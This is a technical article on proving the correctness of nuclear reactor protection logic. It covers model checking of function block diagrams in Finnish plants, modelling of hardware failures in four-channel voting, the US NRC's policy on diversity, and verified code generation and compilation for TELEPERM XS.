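The size of a diagram depends on how regular the set of states is, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a search will be. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman report sizes and checking times for models built in real projects. One model with 76 function blocks had 8.85 × 10⁴⁵ reachable states, and checking a property took about a second. Another had 51 blocks and only 1.75 × 10²⁰ states, but some of its properties took more than a minute on average to check.

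When even symbolic search is too slow, analysts can use bounded model checking, which checks only sequences up to a chosen length. It combines the starting state, the rule for each cycle and the violation into one large formula. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds form a valid counterexample. If there are none, the property holds up to the chosen length, but a longer sequence may still violate it.

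A search must go at least two cycles deep to find the fault in the faulty trip memory. Real timers require deeper searches. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, a three-second timer takes 60 cycles to run out, so a search 50 cycles deep would miss every fault that appears after that. VTT found seven of its 66 issues through bounded search, in 0.2 to 2.3 seconds each. For three of them, the ordinary search would have taken more than several hours.

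Analysts can also simplify a large model without invalidating the proof. Lahtinen (2016), in *Model Checking Large Nuclear Power Plant Safety System Designs*, replaced modules with simpler versions that allow everything the real modules can do and more. If no unsafe behavior is possible in the simpler model, none is possible in the full one. But a counterexample may come from the simplification, so Lahtinen developed an algorithm that automatically looks for a suitable level of detail.

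### What VTT found in Finnish plants

Suppliers of nuclear control systems often keep the code of their function blocks secret, so VTT's analysts write their own model of each type of block from the manuals and connect the models according to the supplier's diagram. They therefore check the diagram, not the code generated from it. When NuSMV produces a counterexample, the analyst first looks for a mistake in the model or the property. VTT reports a design issue only if the source documents leave no other explanation.

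The 66 issues that Pakonen counts up to 2020 came from three projects: the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the replacement of old control systems at the two Loviisa reactors, and the early functional design of the planned Hanhikivi plant. The categories overlap. Besides the 22 issues that involved spurious actuation, 20 depended on very exact timing. In 18, one main cause was an operator taking a wrong action or acting at the wrong moment. Eight needed several systems to interact, and in five the logic froze permanently. Pakonen (2021), in *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, counts 21 timing issues among the same 66, so the classification involves some judgement.

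The table gives examples of spurious actuation from the list by Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman. The times are for one core of an ordinary laptop processor.

| What goes wrong | Blocks | Reachable states | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluctuating measurement leaves a command on without justification | 6 | 3,940 | 1.2 s |
| Invalid readings cause actuation although no valid reading ever crossed the limit | 13 | 1.07 × 10⁸ | 0.2 s |
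| A start command stays on too long after its criteria return at exactly the wrong time | 52 | 9.48 × 10¹⁷ | 140 s |
| After a restart, a controller uses zero as its target and closes a device | 73 | 4.57 × 10¹⁸ | 126 s |
| A test signal stays in memory and causes actuation after the test | 118 | 2.18 × 10²⁴ | 23.7 s |
| A signal stays in memory, so a second signal can cause actuation alone | 130 | 4.52 × 10³⁸ | 0.4 s (bounded) |

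Pakonen's review of the Finnish projects gives the last state count as 4.52 × 10²⁸, so one of the two papers probably has a misprint.

The restart fault shows why some faults are hard to find by testing. If too many measurements are invalid when the system starts, one block outputs a default value of zero. If the measurements then become valid in the same cycle in which someone switches on the controller, a memory block stores the old zero as the target, and the controller orders the device to close because the real measurement is higher. To trigger the fault, a tester would have to restart the system with invalid measurements and then make two unrelated events happen in the same cycle.

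Another fault involved the switches that take a channel out of service. Turning one switch was supposed to block the switches of the other channels, but the blocking signal arrived one cycle late. If operators turned several switches in the same cycle, which they were not supposed to do, all of those channels went out of service together. NuSMV found this sequence in 1.9 seconds.

VTT has continued this work at Olkiluoto 1 and 2, boiling water reactors in service since 1979 and 1982. Their owner, TVO, began renewing selected control systems in 2020. VTT first checked the functional drawings used as the design input, then the detailed logic diagrams from Westinghouse. By 2025, VTT had found several issues of the familiar kinds, including spurious actuation, contradictory commands and frozen logic. Checking both sets makes sense because a supplier can accurately implement a design input that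 already contains a fault.

The total is now higher than 66. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts it at more than a hundred, but that count includes rail projects. The thesis also applies newer techniques that can handle real-valued variables or verify a system in parts, and these have revealed issues in logic that had seemed too complex to check.

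### The operator who resets too early

One issue came from the Finnish model with 56 function blocks. Pakonen has simplified the logic and disguised its origin. While a safety function is active, the logic selects a set point, which is the target value for control. It selects a high set point when the temperature is high and a low one when the temperature returns to normal. The requirement is that once the temperature is normal, the operator can reset the set point to the low value. As a formula, this is

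G(((active ∧ high set point ∧ ¬reset) ∧ X(normal temperature ∧ reset)) → X low set point)

When the function is active with the high set point and reset is off, the low set point must apply in the next cycle if the temperature is then normal and reset is on.

NuSMV found a violation in which the reset signal came on in exactly the cycle when the temperature became normal. Pakonen then looked for a more likely sequence with the same cause:

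1. The temperature is high, and the function is using the high set point.
2. The operator uses the reset while the temperature is still high.
3. The temperature returns to normal. Together with the reset, this switches off an internal signal called ALLOW.
4. Switching off ALLOW also prevents the logic from clearing the high set point, so the high set point stays in force.

After that, the logic can clear the high set point only once the temperature has fallen to a low value and the safety function is active. An early reset by the operator is questionable, but the requirement doesn't make an exception for it. Whether the fault matters depends on what the function controls, which the disguised example leaves out.

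The fault is fairly easy to see in the simplified drawing. In the original, the relevant blocks were scattered across several safety functions, and the analyst came across it while checking a requirement about something else.

### How much the record proves

The best evidence for model checking is that most of these designs had already been through testing or other conventional checks, which had not caught the issues it found. The Loviisa project modified its reactor trip and power control systems because of VTT's results. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, commissioned the Olkiluoto 3 work and calls the method "very effective" for finding defects that a test facility or plant simulator may be unable to reveal.

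It is hard to tell from VTT's count how much danger the method removed, because the count includes any violation of a stated requirement, however unlikely. VTT leaves the physical plant out of its models, so measurements can jump to any value from one cycle to the next. A successful proof therefore covers everything the real plant could do and more, but some counterexamples are far-fetched. In one, a function that should start when a quantity falls below 10 does not start if the quantity drops from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle. Pakonen's *Oops!* paper counts 14 issues that depend partly on such unlikely measurements.

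There is also no count of the faults that VTT missed. Researchers could estimate it by planting known faults in a design and counting how many the analysts find. They could also wait for faults to appear in operation, but nuclear safety software fails so rarely that this would provide little data. The 66 issues show that model checking finds faults that other methods miss, but the fraction it finds is unknown. Nearly all the figures also come from VTT, which developed the working method, sells the service and has to keep the original designs confidential. The regulator and the utilities were involved, so the findings are probably real, but outsiders can't repeat the searches on the real models.

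*Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) mentions that the Korean researchers Yoo, Cha and Jee also applied the method to the function block software of the APR-1400 reactor protection system. They checked whether successive versions of the diagrams were equivalent. This avoids the need to write a complete set of properties, because the old version serves as the requirement, but it cannot detect a mistake that both versions contain.

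### Where the properties come from

A model checker checks only the properties that an analyst specifies. VTT's analysts usually start from the requirements documents and translate each sentence into one or more formulas. They may also use manuals or drawings of the equipment the new system replaces. Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, who include engineers from two utilities, call poorly defined requirements the biggest practical challenge. In a renewal project, the original requirements may exist only as logic diagrams. Requirements for analogue equipment also omit issues that arise only in computers, such as processing cycles, invalid signals and default values at startup, all of which were involved in the restart fault.

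Standard patterns make the translation easier. Nine types of formula revealed 56 of the 66 Finnish issues. The most common, which revealed 13 issues, was G(*p* → *q*), meaning that *q* is true whenever *p* is true. In *Evaluation of visual property specification languages based on practical model-checking experience*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2024) later collected 3,923 properties from nuclear and rail projects to identify the most common types. According to the 2017 paper, the work usually takes days per system rather than weeks, given good tools and well-defined requirements.

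Another safeguard is to have one group write the requirements and another check the program against them. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes this arrangement for a program that keeps people out of areas exposed to radiation at GSI, a particle accelerator laboratory in Germany. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements as tables and diagrams with exact meanings, one team at the physics laboratory CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. Writing the requirements this way removed ambiguities, and the search then exposed discrepancies that the teams corrected.

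A wrongly written property often produces a counterexample that makes no sense, which alerts the analyst to the mistake. But a mistake in the property can also match a mistake in the model, so that the check passes and both go unnoticed. A missing property gives no warning, so much depends on what the analyst thinks to check. In one example from Pakonen's collection *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, last updated in May 2026, the "close" output switched on and off repeatedly if an operator kept a command on after a lower limit had been reached. The model had 152 blocks and 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. Bounded search found the fault once the analyst had written a property forbidding oscillation, an idea prompted by a related fault found in a separate research study.

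Language models can now do part of the translation. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared Claude, ChatGPT and Llama and found that such models can make formal verification much more accessible. But they sometimes misinterpreted specifications, so good requirements and human monitoring remained critical. According to *Automated ITL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026), older translation tools often fail on real industrial documents, which use specialised terminology and leave much of the timing implicit.

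*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic weakness in most existing methods, which concentrate on producing formulas with correct syntax and do not ensure that the formulas match the meaning of the requirements. For example, G(vote → trip) and G(trip → vote) are both syntactically correct, but the first forbids a missed trip and the second forbids a spurious one. A model checker would accept either formula.

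None of these three studies is about reactors. Language models are also improving quickly, so the error rates will probably fall. Translation is the easier part to check, since an engineer can compare a formula with the sentence it came from. A language model could also suggest the mirror image of every property, which is largely mechanical. It is less clear how well it would identify a requirement that nobody has written down, such as the ban on oscillation.

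## Proving correct behaviour when hardware fails

VTT's searches of the Finnish designs assumed that the hardware never fails. But sensors drift, wires come loose and computers overheat, and a protection system has several channels so that it can keep working when this happens. Whether it does depends partly on how its logic handles a signal that is wrong, late or missing. To prove that the logic handles such signals correctly, an analyst has to include hardware failures in the model.

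### Faults, failures and shared causes

Suppose the pressure sensor in channel D has a cracked solder joint. The crack is a fault, a defect that may have no effect for months. If the joint then opens and the sensor keeps reporting normal pressure whatever the real pressure is, the sensor has failed, meaning it no longer does its job. Software can contain faults too. A mistyped limit is a fault from the day someone types it, but it causes a failure only when a reading falls between the wrong limit and the right one.

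The single failure criterion requires a safety function to still work after any one component fails. In *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019) follow the Finnish regulator in counting a failure and its consequences as a single failure. For example, if channel D's power supply fails and disables the channel's sensor and computer, that is still one failure, and the other three channels must perform the safety function without D.

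A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail for the same reason. If a technician calibrates all four pressure sensors against a gauge that reads low, all four sensors will read low. Physical separation keeps the power supply's failure in channel D from affecting the other channels, but it doesn't prevent a calibration error shared by all four.

### One bad vote among four

In the two-out-of-four vote, suppose A, B and C are healthy and D is stuck. The healthy channels have eight possible combinations of votes.

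| Healthy channels voting for a trip | Combinations | D stuck at "no trip" | D stuck at "trip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No trip | No trip |
| One | 3 | No trip | Trip |
| Two | 3 | Trip | Trip |
| Three | 1 | Trip | Trip |

In a real emergency, all three healthy channels vote for a trip and the reactor shuts down, whichever way D is stuck. In normal operation none of them do, and the reactor keeps running. So one failed channel can't block a shutdown or cause one by itself.

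If D is stuck at "trip", however, a single false alarm from another channel shuts the reactor down, as the row with one healthy vote shows.

A failed channel may also change its vote from moment to moment. Let *h* be the number of healthy channels voting for a trip and *d* be the vote of the failed channel D, either 0 or 1. The reactor trips when *h* + *d* is at least 2. If *h* is 2 or 3, the sum is at least 2 for either value of *d*, so the reactor trips. If *h* is 0, the sum is at most 1, so it does not trip. The result therefore holds however D votes, even if its vote keeps changing.

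Finland has a stricter rule, called N+2, which requires its most critical systems to survive a single failure while another redundant part is out of service for maintenance. Suppose C is out of service and casts no vote, and D fails. In an emergency, A and B still supply the two votes needed. In normal operation, D can cast only one false vote, which is too few, so the vote passes this test as well. With only three channels, the same vote would fail the test because only one healthy channel would remain. Pakonen and colleagues note that Finnish digital systems in the highest safety class always have four channels in practice.

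### Putting failures and delays into a model

The algebra works because *d* can take either value. A model checker can apply the same idea to logic with timers and memory. The analyst cuts a signal line in the model and inserts a failure block. At any cycle, this block can enter a fault mode and replace the true value with any value the signal could have. It can also set the signal's validity bit to either value, so the failure may be flagged or may look like a healthy reading. The model checker treats these choices as extra inputs, and a property is proved only if it holds for every sequence of them.

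This approach saves the analyst from listing every way a sensor or processor can break. It even covers a computer with some outputs stuck on and others stuck off, which Pakonen and Buzhinsky think could happen if the processor's cooling fails. But the model checker may produce a counterexample that no real failure would cause, and the analyst then has to judge whether it matters.

Messages between channels can also arrive late. A delay block passes on either the current value of a signal or the value from the previous cycle, and a chain of six blocks can delay a signal by up to six cycles. Signals that travel in the same message must be delayed together. A further restriction prevents the block from losing a change in the signal.

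In *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions*, Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2019) allowed sensor readings to arrive up to three cycles late and the channels' messages to the voting logic up to six. These delays are long enough for the messages to arrive in any order. For example, suppose the four channels detect high pressure after 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles, and their messages then take 6, 4, 2 and 0 cycles. The messages arrive after 6, 5, 4 and 3 cycles, the reverse of the order in which the channels detected the pressure.

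### Why the early models grew too large

Failure blocks make state explosion worse. According to Pakonen and colleagues, a failure block that chooses between two values and two validity settings makes the state space at least four times larger. At that rate, 40 such blocks would multiply it by about 10²⁴.

Early work therefore had to keep either the system or the failures simple. In *Verification of Safety Logic Designs by Model Checking*, Björkman, Frits and colleagues (2009) studied a two-channel system that shuts a process down in steps. They let one input signal for each measured quantity fail and assumed that the logic ran correctly. Each search took 70 seconds or less. No failure prevented a needed shutdown, but an undetected false signal could start an unnecessary one. The team expected this because either channel could start the shutdown alone.

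A later VTT model by Lahtinen covered seven four-channel systems and gave each device its own failures. To make this manageable, Lahtinen used only blocks without memory and left out validity bits and communication delays. Even then, as Buzhinsky and Pakonen recount, exact symbolic search was not feasible, and Lahtinen could verify only conditions that must hold at every moment. Leaving out memory is a serious limitation, because 68% of the 57 design issues that VTT had found by 2019 were in designs with memory blocks.

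### One failing channel and one healthy voter

Buzhinsky and Pakonen kept the detailed logic and simplified the failures. Their example was the protection system of the U.S. EPR, a version of a European pressurised water reactor that Areva proposed for the United States. The NRC had published much of the design, and Buzhinsky and Pakonen invented the details they could not find. Each of the system's four channels has a measuring computer, which compares sensor readings with limits, and a voting computer, which collects the results from all four channels and decides whether to trip.

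A full model would need eight computers, any of which might fail. Buzhinsky and Pakonen reduced it to five as follows:

1. The single failure criterion concerns one failure at a time, so only one channel needs failure blocks.
2. The voting computers do not send each other signals. To prove something about a healthy one, the model needs that computer and the four measuring computers that feed it. They kept the voting computer in channel 1.
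3. The failure could be in channel 2, 3 or 4. The voting computer treats these channels alike, so a result with channel 2 failing also holds for the other two.
4. The four channels are identical, so a result for channel 1's voting computer holds for every healthy voting computer.

The third step depends on the voting logic being symmetric, which a wiring mistake in the diagram could break. For example, if channel 3's signal were connected to two inputs of the vote, a failure there would count twice. The analyst can check for such mistakes by putting two copies of the voting logic in a model, giving the second copy the four channels' signals in a different order, and using NuSMV to prove that the outputs always match. Four signals have 24 possible orders, so the analyst compares the original order with 23 others. These checks took a few seconds for each type of computer.

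### What the searches could prove

Pakonen and Buzhinsky first tried the method on 13 requirements for a fictitious safety function in the same protection system. The model had 7.3 × 10³¹ reachable states before they added any failures. Exact checking of properties written with operators such as "always" and "next" took 3 seconds with healthy hardware and 38 seconds with one failing channel. Once they added delays, exact checking did not settle any property within eight hours. Bounded checking, which covers only violations up to a chosen length, took 138 seconds with both failures and delays.

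The larger study of the reactor trip function had 42 properties. Thirty-four were about the response to a request, five were about spurious actuation, two required that outputs could always still change, and one required the outputs to be consistent with each other. Each search had a limit of ten minutes on one processor core.

Bounded search finished within the limit for every property it could handle, with or without failures and delays. Exact search usually finished when delays were left out, but often ran out of time when they were included. Bounded search cannot check the two properties about outputs that can still change. NuSMV proved them with delays left out, but many of the searches that included delays were still unfinished after an hour.

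The bounded searches covered sequences of up to 21 cycles, and the longest counterexample found had 14. Buzhinsky and Pakonen take this gap as evidence that they searched far enough. This is reasonable evidence, but the searches would have missed a violation that needs 22 cycles. The results with delays therefore come mostly from thorough searches for errors, and only the exact searches are proofs.

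One group of properties measured how much protection a failure takes away. Each required that a trip happen only if pressure or neutron flux had been too high in at least a certain number of channels. With healthy hardware the number was two. With a failing channel it fell to one, as in the last column of the voting table. That left open whether the one channel might be the failing one, so Buzhinsky and Pakonen checked a stricter property, which counted only high readings in the healthy channels. It held, so the failing channel could not trip the reactor alone. (The property uses the "once" operator, so a high reading from long ago also satisfies it.)

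Pakonen and colleagues then added single failures to 13 models from real four-channel systems. The largest increase in any model's average checking time was about 16 seconds, from 64 to 80. One model grew from 8.85 × 10⁴⁵ to 3.12 × 10⁵⁹ states, yet NuSMV needed less than two seconds per property on average. But the models had already run without severe performance problems, and the team checked only four to seven properties on each. They found no new design issues, so it is still unclear how often a hardware failure would expose a hidden fault in real logic.

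### Several systems and real time

A reactor has several layers of defence, and they can interfere with each other. Buzhinsky and Pakonen extended the EPR model with a two-channel automation system that acts before the protection system. If readings drift slightly, the automation system lowers the control rods in short steps, and it can raise them again later. If readings drift further, the protection system trips the reactor and stops the automation system from raising the rods. A priority system passes commands to the rods and gives precedence to those from the protection system.

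The protection and priority systems carry out the trip together, so the single failure criterion applies to them as a whole. The automation system belongs to a lower safety class, and the model allows it to have a separate failure at the same time.

Modelling the systems together removes some false alarms, because a model of the priority system alone has to allow every combination of commands, including some that the other systems never send. As with Lahtinen's simplified modules, a proof that something must always happen in the standalone model still holds in the combined model, but a proof that something remains possible may not. For example, an output that can change in the standalone model might be permanently stuck in the combined model because the other systems never send the command it needs.

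Choosing where to put the failures is harder with several systems, because the connections between them are not fully symmetric. Buzhinsky and Pakonen worked out by hand which locations would be most harmful, and a mistake in that analysis could invalidate a proof without NuSMV detecting it. *Symmetry Breaking in Model Checking of Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2020) automates the use of symmetry and applies it to three safety functions spread over four systems.

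None of these models can show that a trip comes within a certain number of milliseconds, because their cycles do not correspond to a fixed length of time. The computers in a real system also start their cycles at different moments. *Timed model checking of fault-tolerant nuclear I&C systems* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2020) therefore gives each computer its own clock and a 50-millisecond cycle. If the pressure rises and stays high, the signal may take 50 milliseconds to reach the measuring computer and wait another 50 for that computer's next cycle. The network can add 150 and the voting computer's cycle another 50, so the longest delay is 300 milliseconds.

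Buzhinsky and Pakonen wrote 48 properties, 28 of which contained time limits, and allowed an hour for each search. With one failing channel, bounded search found violations of 22 of the 28, typically within seconds. Many of these violations were deliberate, since the team wrote the same requirement in stronger and weaker versions. For example, one version requires the system to trip within 300 milliseconds when pressure is high in any one channel. The system should violate this version, because one channel is not supposed to be enough to cause a trip. Buzhinsky and Pakonen describe the version with high pressure in all four channels as satisfied. But their exact method did not prove any property with a time limit, even on healthy hardware, so this probably means only that they found no violation. Of the 20 properties without time limits, the exact method proved nine for healthy hardware and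 seven with one failing channel.

### When all the channels fail together

All four channels of a protection system usually run the same program. Suppose its pressure limit should be 2450, but a programmer typed 2540. At a pressure of 2500, all four channels vote "no trip" even though every sensor and computer works perfectly. Adding more channels with the same program wouldn't help. The proof that the system tolerates one failed channel is still valid, but it doesn't cover this error because it assumes that the other three channels vote correctly.

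The EPR studies leave out common-cause failures. Ordinary model checking can find some of their causes, because a mistake in the diagram is present in every channel of the model. Checking a property with the correct limit would expose the incorrect 2540. It would not detect a wrong limit in the requirement, or a fault in the operating system or the compiler.

The usual answer is diversity, which means adding a second system different enough that the same cause is unlikely to disable both. It might come from another supplier, use another technology or work on another physical principle. At Darlington, for instance, one shutdown system uses solid rods and the other injects a liquid.

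Diversity has drawbacks too. If either system can shut the reactor down, each adds its own false trips, and Pakonen and colleagues warn that more layers of defence can increase the risk of spurious actuation. Two different programs may also share a mistake, as Canada's regulator pointed out at Darlington, and both may follow the same wrong requirement.

### The American dispute over diversity

How much diversity a plant needs has long been debated in the United States. A 1993 NRC policy required applicants to consider a common-cause failure of a digital system during every event in the plant's accident analysis. If that failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one.

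Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), who work at the NRC, describe the dispute in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*. They report that plant operators complain that reviews of digital protection systems are slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that the guidance is too prescriptive, especially about diversity. The industry wants requirements to depend on risk. It tries to show that a failed protection system would add little risk, based on an analysis of the whole plant, and concludes that the regulator could accept less assurance.

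The staff answer that diversity compensates for residual uncertainty, the doubt that remains after all the design work and checking. A plant that wants less diversity therefore has to reduce that doubt, which requires a better risk analysis and, according to the staff, could take a long time.

The staff have a strong point, because such an analysis needs an estimate of how likely the software is to fail in every channel at once. Pakonen and colleagues report that experts disagree on how to treat software reliability in risk analysis, and that there is little operating data to support an estimate. The industry can fairly reply that a second system has its own risks and costs. Proof may help because it directly reduces doubt about the logic, and the NRC has paid for a demonstration protection system to explore this.

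The NRC's Commission relaxed the policy in May 2023. Under the *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant may now show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, that its effects are limited, or that it is not significant for risk. The applicant may rely on design techniques other than diversity, but must justify them more strongly where the risk is greater. If the failure is significant and the applicant does not show that other measures are adequate, the plant must still have a diverse means, which can be a system of lower safety class or, if there is enough time, manual action by an operator. The control room also needs independent, diverse displays and controls for critical safety functions, unless the applicant justifies another approach.

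Formal verification could presumably count as one of these design techniques, although the policy does not mention it. It would be hardest to rely on for a reactor trip, where a common-cause failure could matter most. The applicant would also have to address everything outside the proof, such as the compiler and the hardware.

The NRC added the policy to its review guidance in 2024, but the argument continued. The agenda for a February 2026 meeting between the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, included how to define "credible, realistic failures", with common-cause failure as the example (NRC, 2026).

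On 20 November 2026 the NRC proposed another change, to its guidance on upgrades at existing plants. US rules let owners make some changes without the regulator's prior approval. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that people had taken to exclude reactor protection systems from this route, which the NRC says "gave a mistaken impression". Owners who upgrade these systems without prior approval would still have to assess software common-cause failure. The NRC is accepting comments for 30 days, after which its staff will decide whether to issue the draft.

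## Carrying the proof from the design to the running code

VTT's searches and the EPR studies were about function block diagrams, but a reactor's protection system runs machine code. A tool generates a program from the diagram, a compiler translates it into machine code, and a processor executes that code. A property proved of the diagram holds in the plant only if each step preserves it.

Suppose a diagram contains a correct two-out-of-four vote, but the code generator connects channel C's signal to two of the vote's inputs and leaves out channel D. The proof about the diagram is still valid, but the running program ignores D and trips whenever C alone votes to trip.

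Engineers can guard against translation errors by checking each translation after it happens, or by proving once that the translator is always correct. Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform does both, checking every translation from diagram to program and then using a compiler that has a general proof of correctness.

### From the diagram to C code

Engineers who use TELEPERM XS only draw the diagram. The later steps run automatically, and Berard and Kreckel, both of Framatome, write that nobody is permitted to intervene. A code generator turns the diagram into a C program. The program calls a ready-made library routine for each block, and the rest of its code moves signals between blocks.

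A separate checking program then reads the diagram and the C code and makes four comparisons:

1. Every block in the code has an exact counterpart in the diagram, with the same type and parameters, and the code leaves no block out.
2. The inputs, outputs and network messages match, including the signals that each message contains.
3. Every connection joins the same blocks in both, and the code has no extra connections.
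4. For every connection, the code calls the sending block before the receiving block.

The third comparison would catch the faulty vote, because the diagram has a line from channel D that is missing from the code. The fourth is necessary because a program has to run the blocks one at a time, in an order that a diagram doesn't specify.

The example diagram in the paper includes blocks named ADD1, CO1, MUL1 and SWITCH1. ADD1 and CO1 must both run before MUL1, which must run before SWITCH1. To see why, suppose ADD1 adds two pressure readings, CO1 supplies the number 0.5, MUL1 multiplies the two results to get the average, and SWITCH1 passes the average on. These four blocks can run in 24 possible orders, but only the first two in this table are acceptable.

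| Order in the code | ADD1 before MUL1? | CO1 before MUL1? | MUL1 before SWITCH1? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD1, CO1, MUL1, SWITCH1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| CO1, ADD1, MUL1, SWITCH1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| CO1, MUL1, ADD1, SWITCH1 | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| ADD1, CO1, SWITCH1, MUL1 | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |

Suppose the blocks run in the third order and both readings rise from 2400 in one cycle to 2460 in the next. In the second cycle, MUL1 runs before ADD1 has added the new readings, so it halves the old sum of 4800 and produces 2400. The correct average of 2460 appears one cycle late. A tester who held the pressure steady would see the right answer from the second cycle onwards and could easily miss the error.

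ADD1 and CO1 may run in either order, so the checker has to test each connection separately instead of comparing the code with a single correct list. Two older tools, RETRANS for TELEPERM XS and GET-R1 for a Russian platform, rely on an order stored with the diagram. Berard and Kreckel object that the stored order is not part of the specification, because the code generator chooses it and often writes it into the file.

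Under the ordinary rule, each block in the example's feedback loop (ADD3, SWITCH2 and DELAY1) would have to run before itself. The checker avoids this by splitting DELAY1 into one part that outputs the value from the previous cycle and another that stores the new value for the next cycle. Neither part has to wait for the other within a cycle, so the remaining connections can be put in order.

If all four comparisons succeed, the code has the same structure as the diagram and respects its order, which Berard and Kreckel regard as a proof that the meaning is the same. But the checker compares blocks only by type, so the separate qualification of the library has to establish that the routine for a multiplication block really multiplies. A Korean team also checked the contents of the blocks, by translating them and the diagram into a hardware description language and checking the result against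 the C program.

The checker could also contain a mistake. Framatome guards against this through diversity, forbidding the checker to share any source code with the code generator, so that one hidden fault can't both create an error and conceal it.

### A compiler with a proof

Once the checker has finished successfully, a compiler called CompCert translates the C program into assembly code, a readable form of the instructions for an ARM processor. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states CompCert's theorem. If compilation succeeds and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program. The theorem doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading the fifth item in a list of four, so someone has to rule that out separately.

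CompCert translates in stages, each of which rewrites the program in a form closer to machine instructions. Its developers proved that each of the main stages preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole series does too. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, checks the proof whenever someone builds CompCert from source code. The proof covers every program that CompCert can compile, whereas Framatome's diagram checker has to examine each new program.

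Many verification projects trust an ordinary compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes one such tool, which verifies generated C code but relies on the compiler Clang. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that Clang is well tested and that the generated code uses only a well-understood part of C. The same argument would apply to the plain code in TELEPERM XS. But according to Monniaux and Boulmé, CompCert releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers, so its proof seems to make a large practical difference.

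### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof assumes to be correct. John Rushby introduced the idea in computer security in 1981. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs.

For TELEPERM XS, the list includes Framatome's library and diagram checker, and the parts in and around CompCert that Monniaux and Boulmé identify.

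| Component | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Block library | Each routine computes what its block is meant to compute |
| Diagram checker | It detects every difference that matters |
| Rocq | It accepts only valid proofs |
| Extraction tool and OCaml | They turn the proved compiler into a running program without changing what it does |
| Formal definition of C | It agrees with the C standard |
| CompCert's front end | Its unproved parts read the program text correctly |
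| CompCert's final stage | It expands and prints the assembly instructions correctly |
| Assembler and linker | They produce the right machine code and join the pieces correctly |
| Calling conventions | Code from different compilers exchanges values in the same way |
| Processor | It carries out instructions as the formal model specifies |

Some of these assumptions are more doubtful than others. Coq has averaged about one critical bug a year, but a bug would affect CompCert only if its developers accidentally triggered it and "proved" a false claim about the compiler as a result, without noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé think this very unlikely. None of the bugs they found was in a proved part of CompCert, and most were in the final stage, where unproved code writes out the instructions.

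One of these bugs was in a version of CompCert for the KVX processor. The compiler printed the instruction for "*a* and *b*" where it should have printed the one for "not (*a* and *b*)". Programs rarely need the latter, and the developers found the bug only when they compiled randomly generated programs.

Another bug is more relevant to reactor software. CompCert has a built-in operation for copying a block of memory, which its unproved final stage expands into individual instructions. On four processor families, including ARM, a mistake in this expansion could produce wrong code without warning. TELEPERM XS programs often copy blocks of memory because they represent each signal as a small data structure. CompCert's developers have fixed the bug, and neither paper reports that it affected a reactor, but it shows that even a small unproved part of the compiler can matter.

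Berard and Kreckel have since moved most of this expansion into the proved part of the compiler. A proved stage now breaks each copy into pieces small enough for the hardware to handle directly, and the unproved code only translates each piece into the matching instructions. They originally aimed to make the code faster. On 82 processors running an actual safety system's software, the routines that bring in input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, or 1.90 times as fast when the code generator also sorted the signals. The new version is not yet part of the TELEPERM XS product.

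Other tools can shorten the list further. In an earlier nuclear project that used CompCert, engineers checked the assembler and linker by running a program called Valex, which compared the finished machine code with CompCert's internal version. Developers could also skip C by using Vélus, a research compiler that translates a language for control software directly into one of CompCert's internal languages, with a proof that the translation is correct. However, Vélus does not yet seem to work with the graphical diagrams that the nuclear industry uses.

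Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating system kernel seL4, has a more basic objection to relying on CompCert. Two proofs about a C program can be combined only if they rely on the same meaning of C, and Heiser cannot be certain that CompCert's assumptions about C match those in the seL4 proofs. He prefers to compile with an ordinary compiler and check the resulting machine code. The same concern applies to TELEPERM XS, where the diagram checker and CompCert each interpret the C program. It is probably less serious there, because the generated code is simple and Framatome restricts it to a subset of C that avoids the language's ambiguities.

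Even a complete chain of proofs would show only that the machine code matches the diagram. Berard and Kreckel write that verified translation "does not and will not obsolete" validation of the whole system. They think its main value is to justify relying on model checking and simulation, which engineers usually run on the diagrams. It may also make small changes to a diagram easier to introduce later.

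### HARDENS: a trip system designed for proof

Framatome added proof to an established way of building control software. The NRC wanted to know what engineers could achieve by designing a protection system for proof from the beginning. In this approach, called correct-by-construction design, developers produce the evidence as the design progresses. Birla and colleagues expect it to work because the logic of a protection system is simple and because, in other industries, defects cost far more to fix when engineers find them late.

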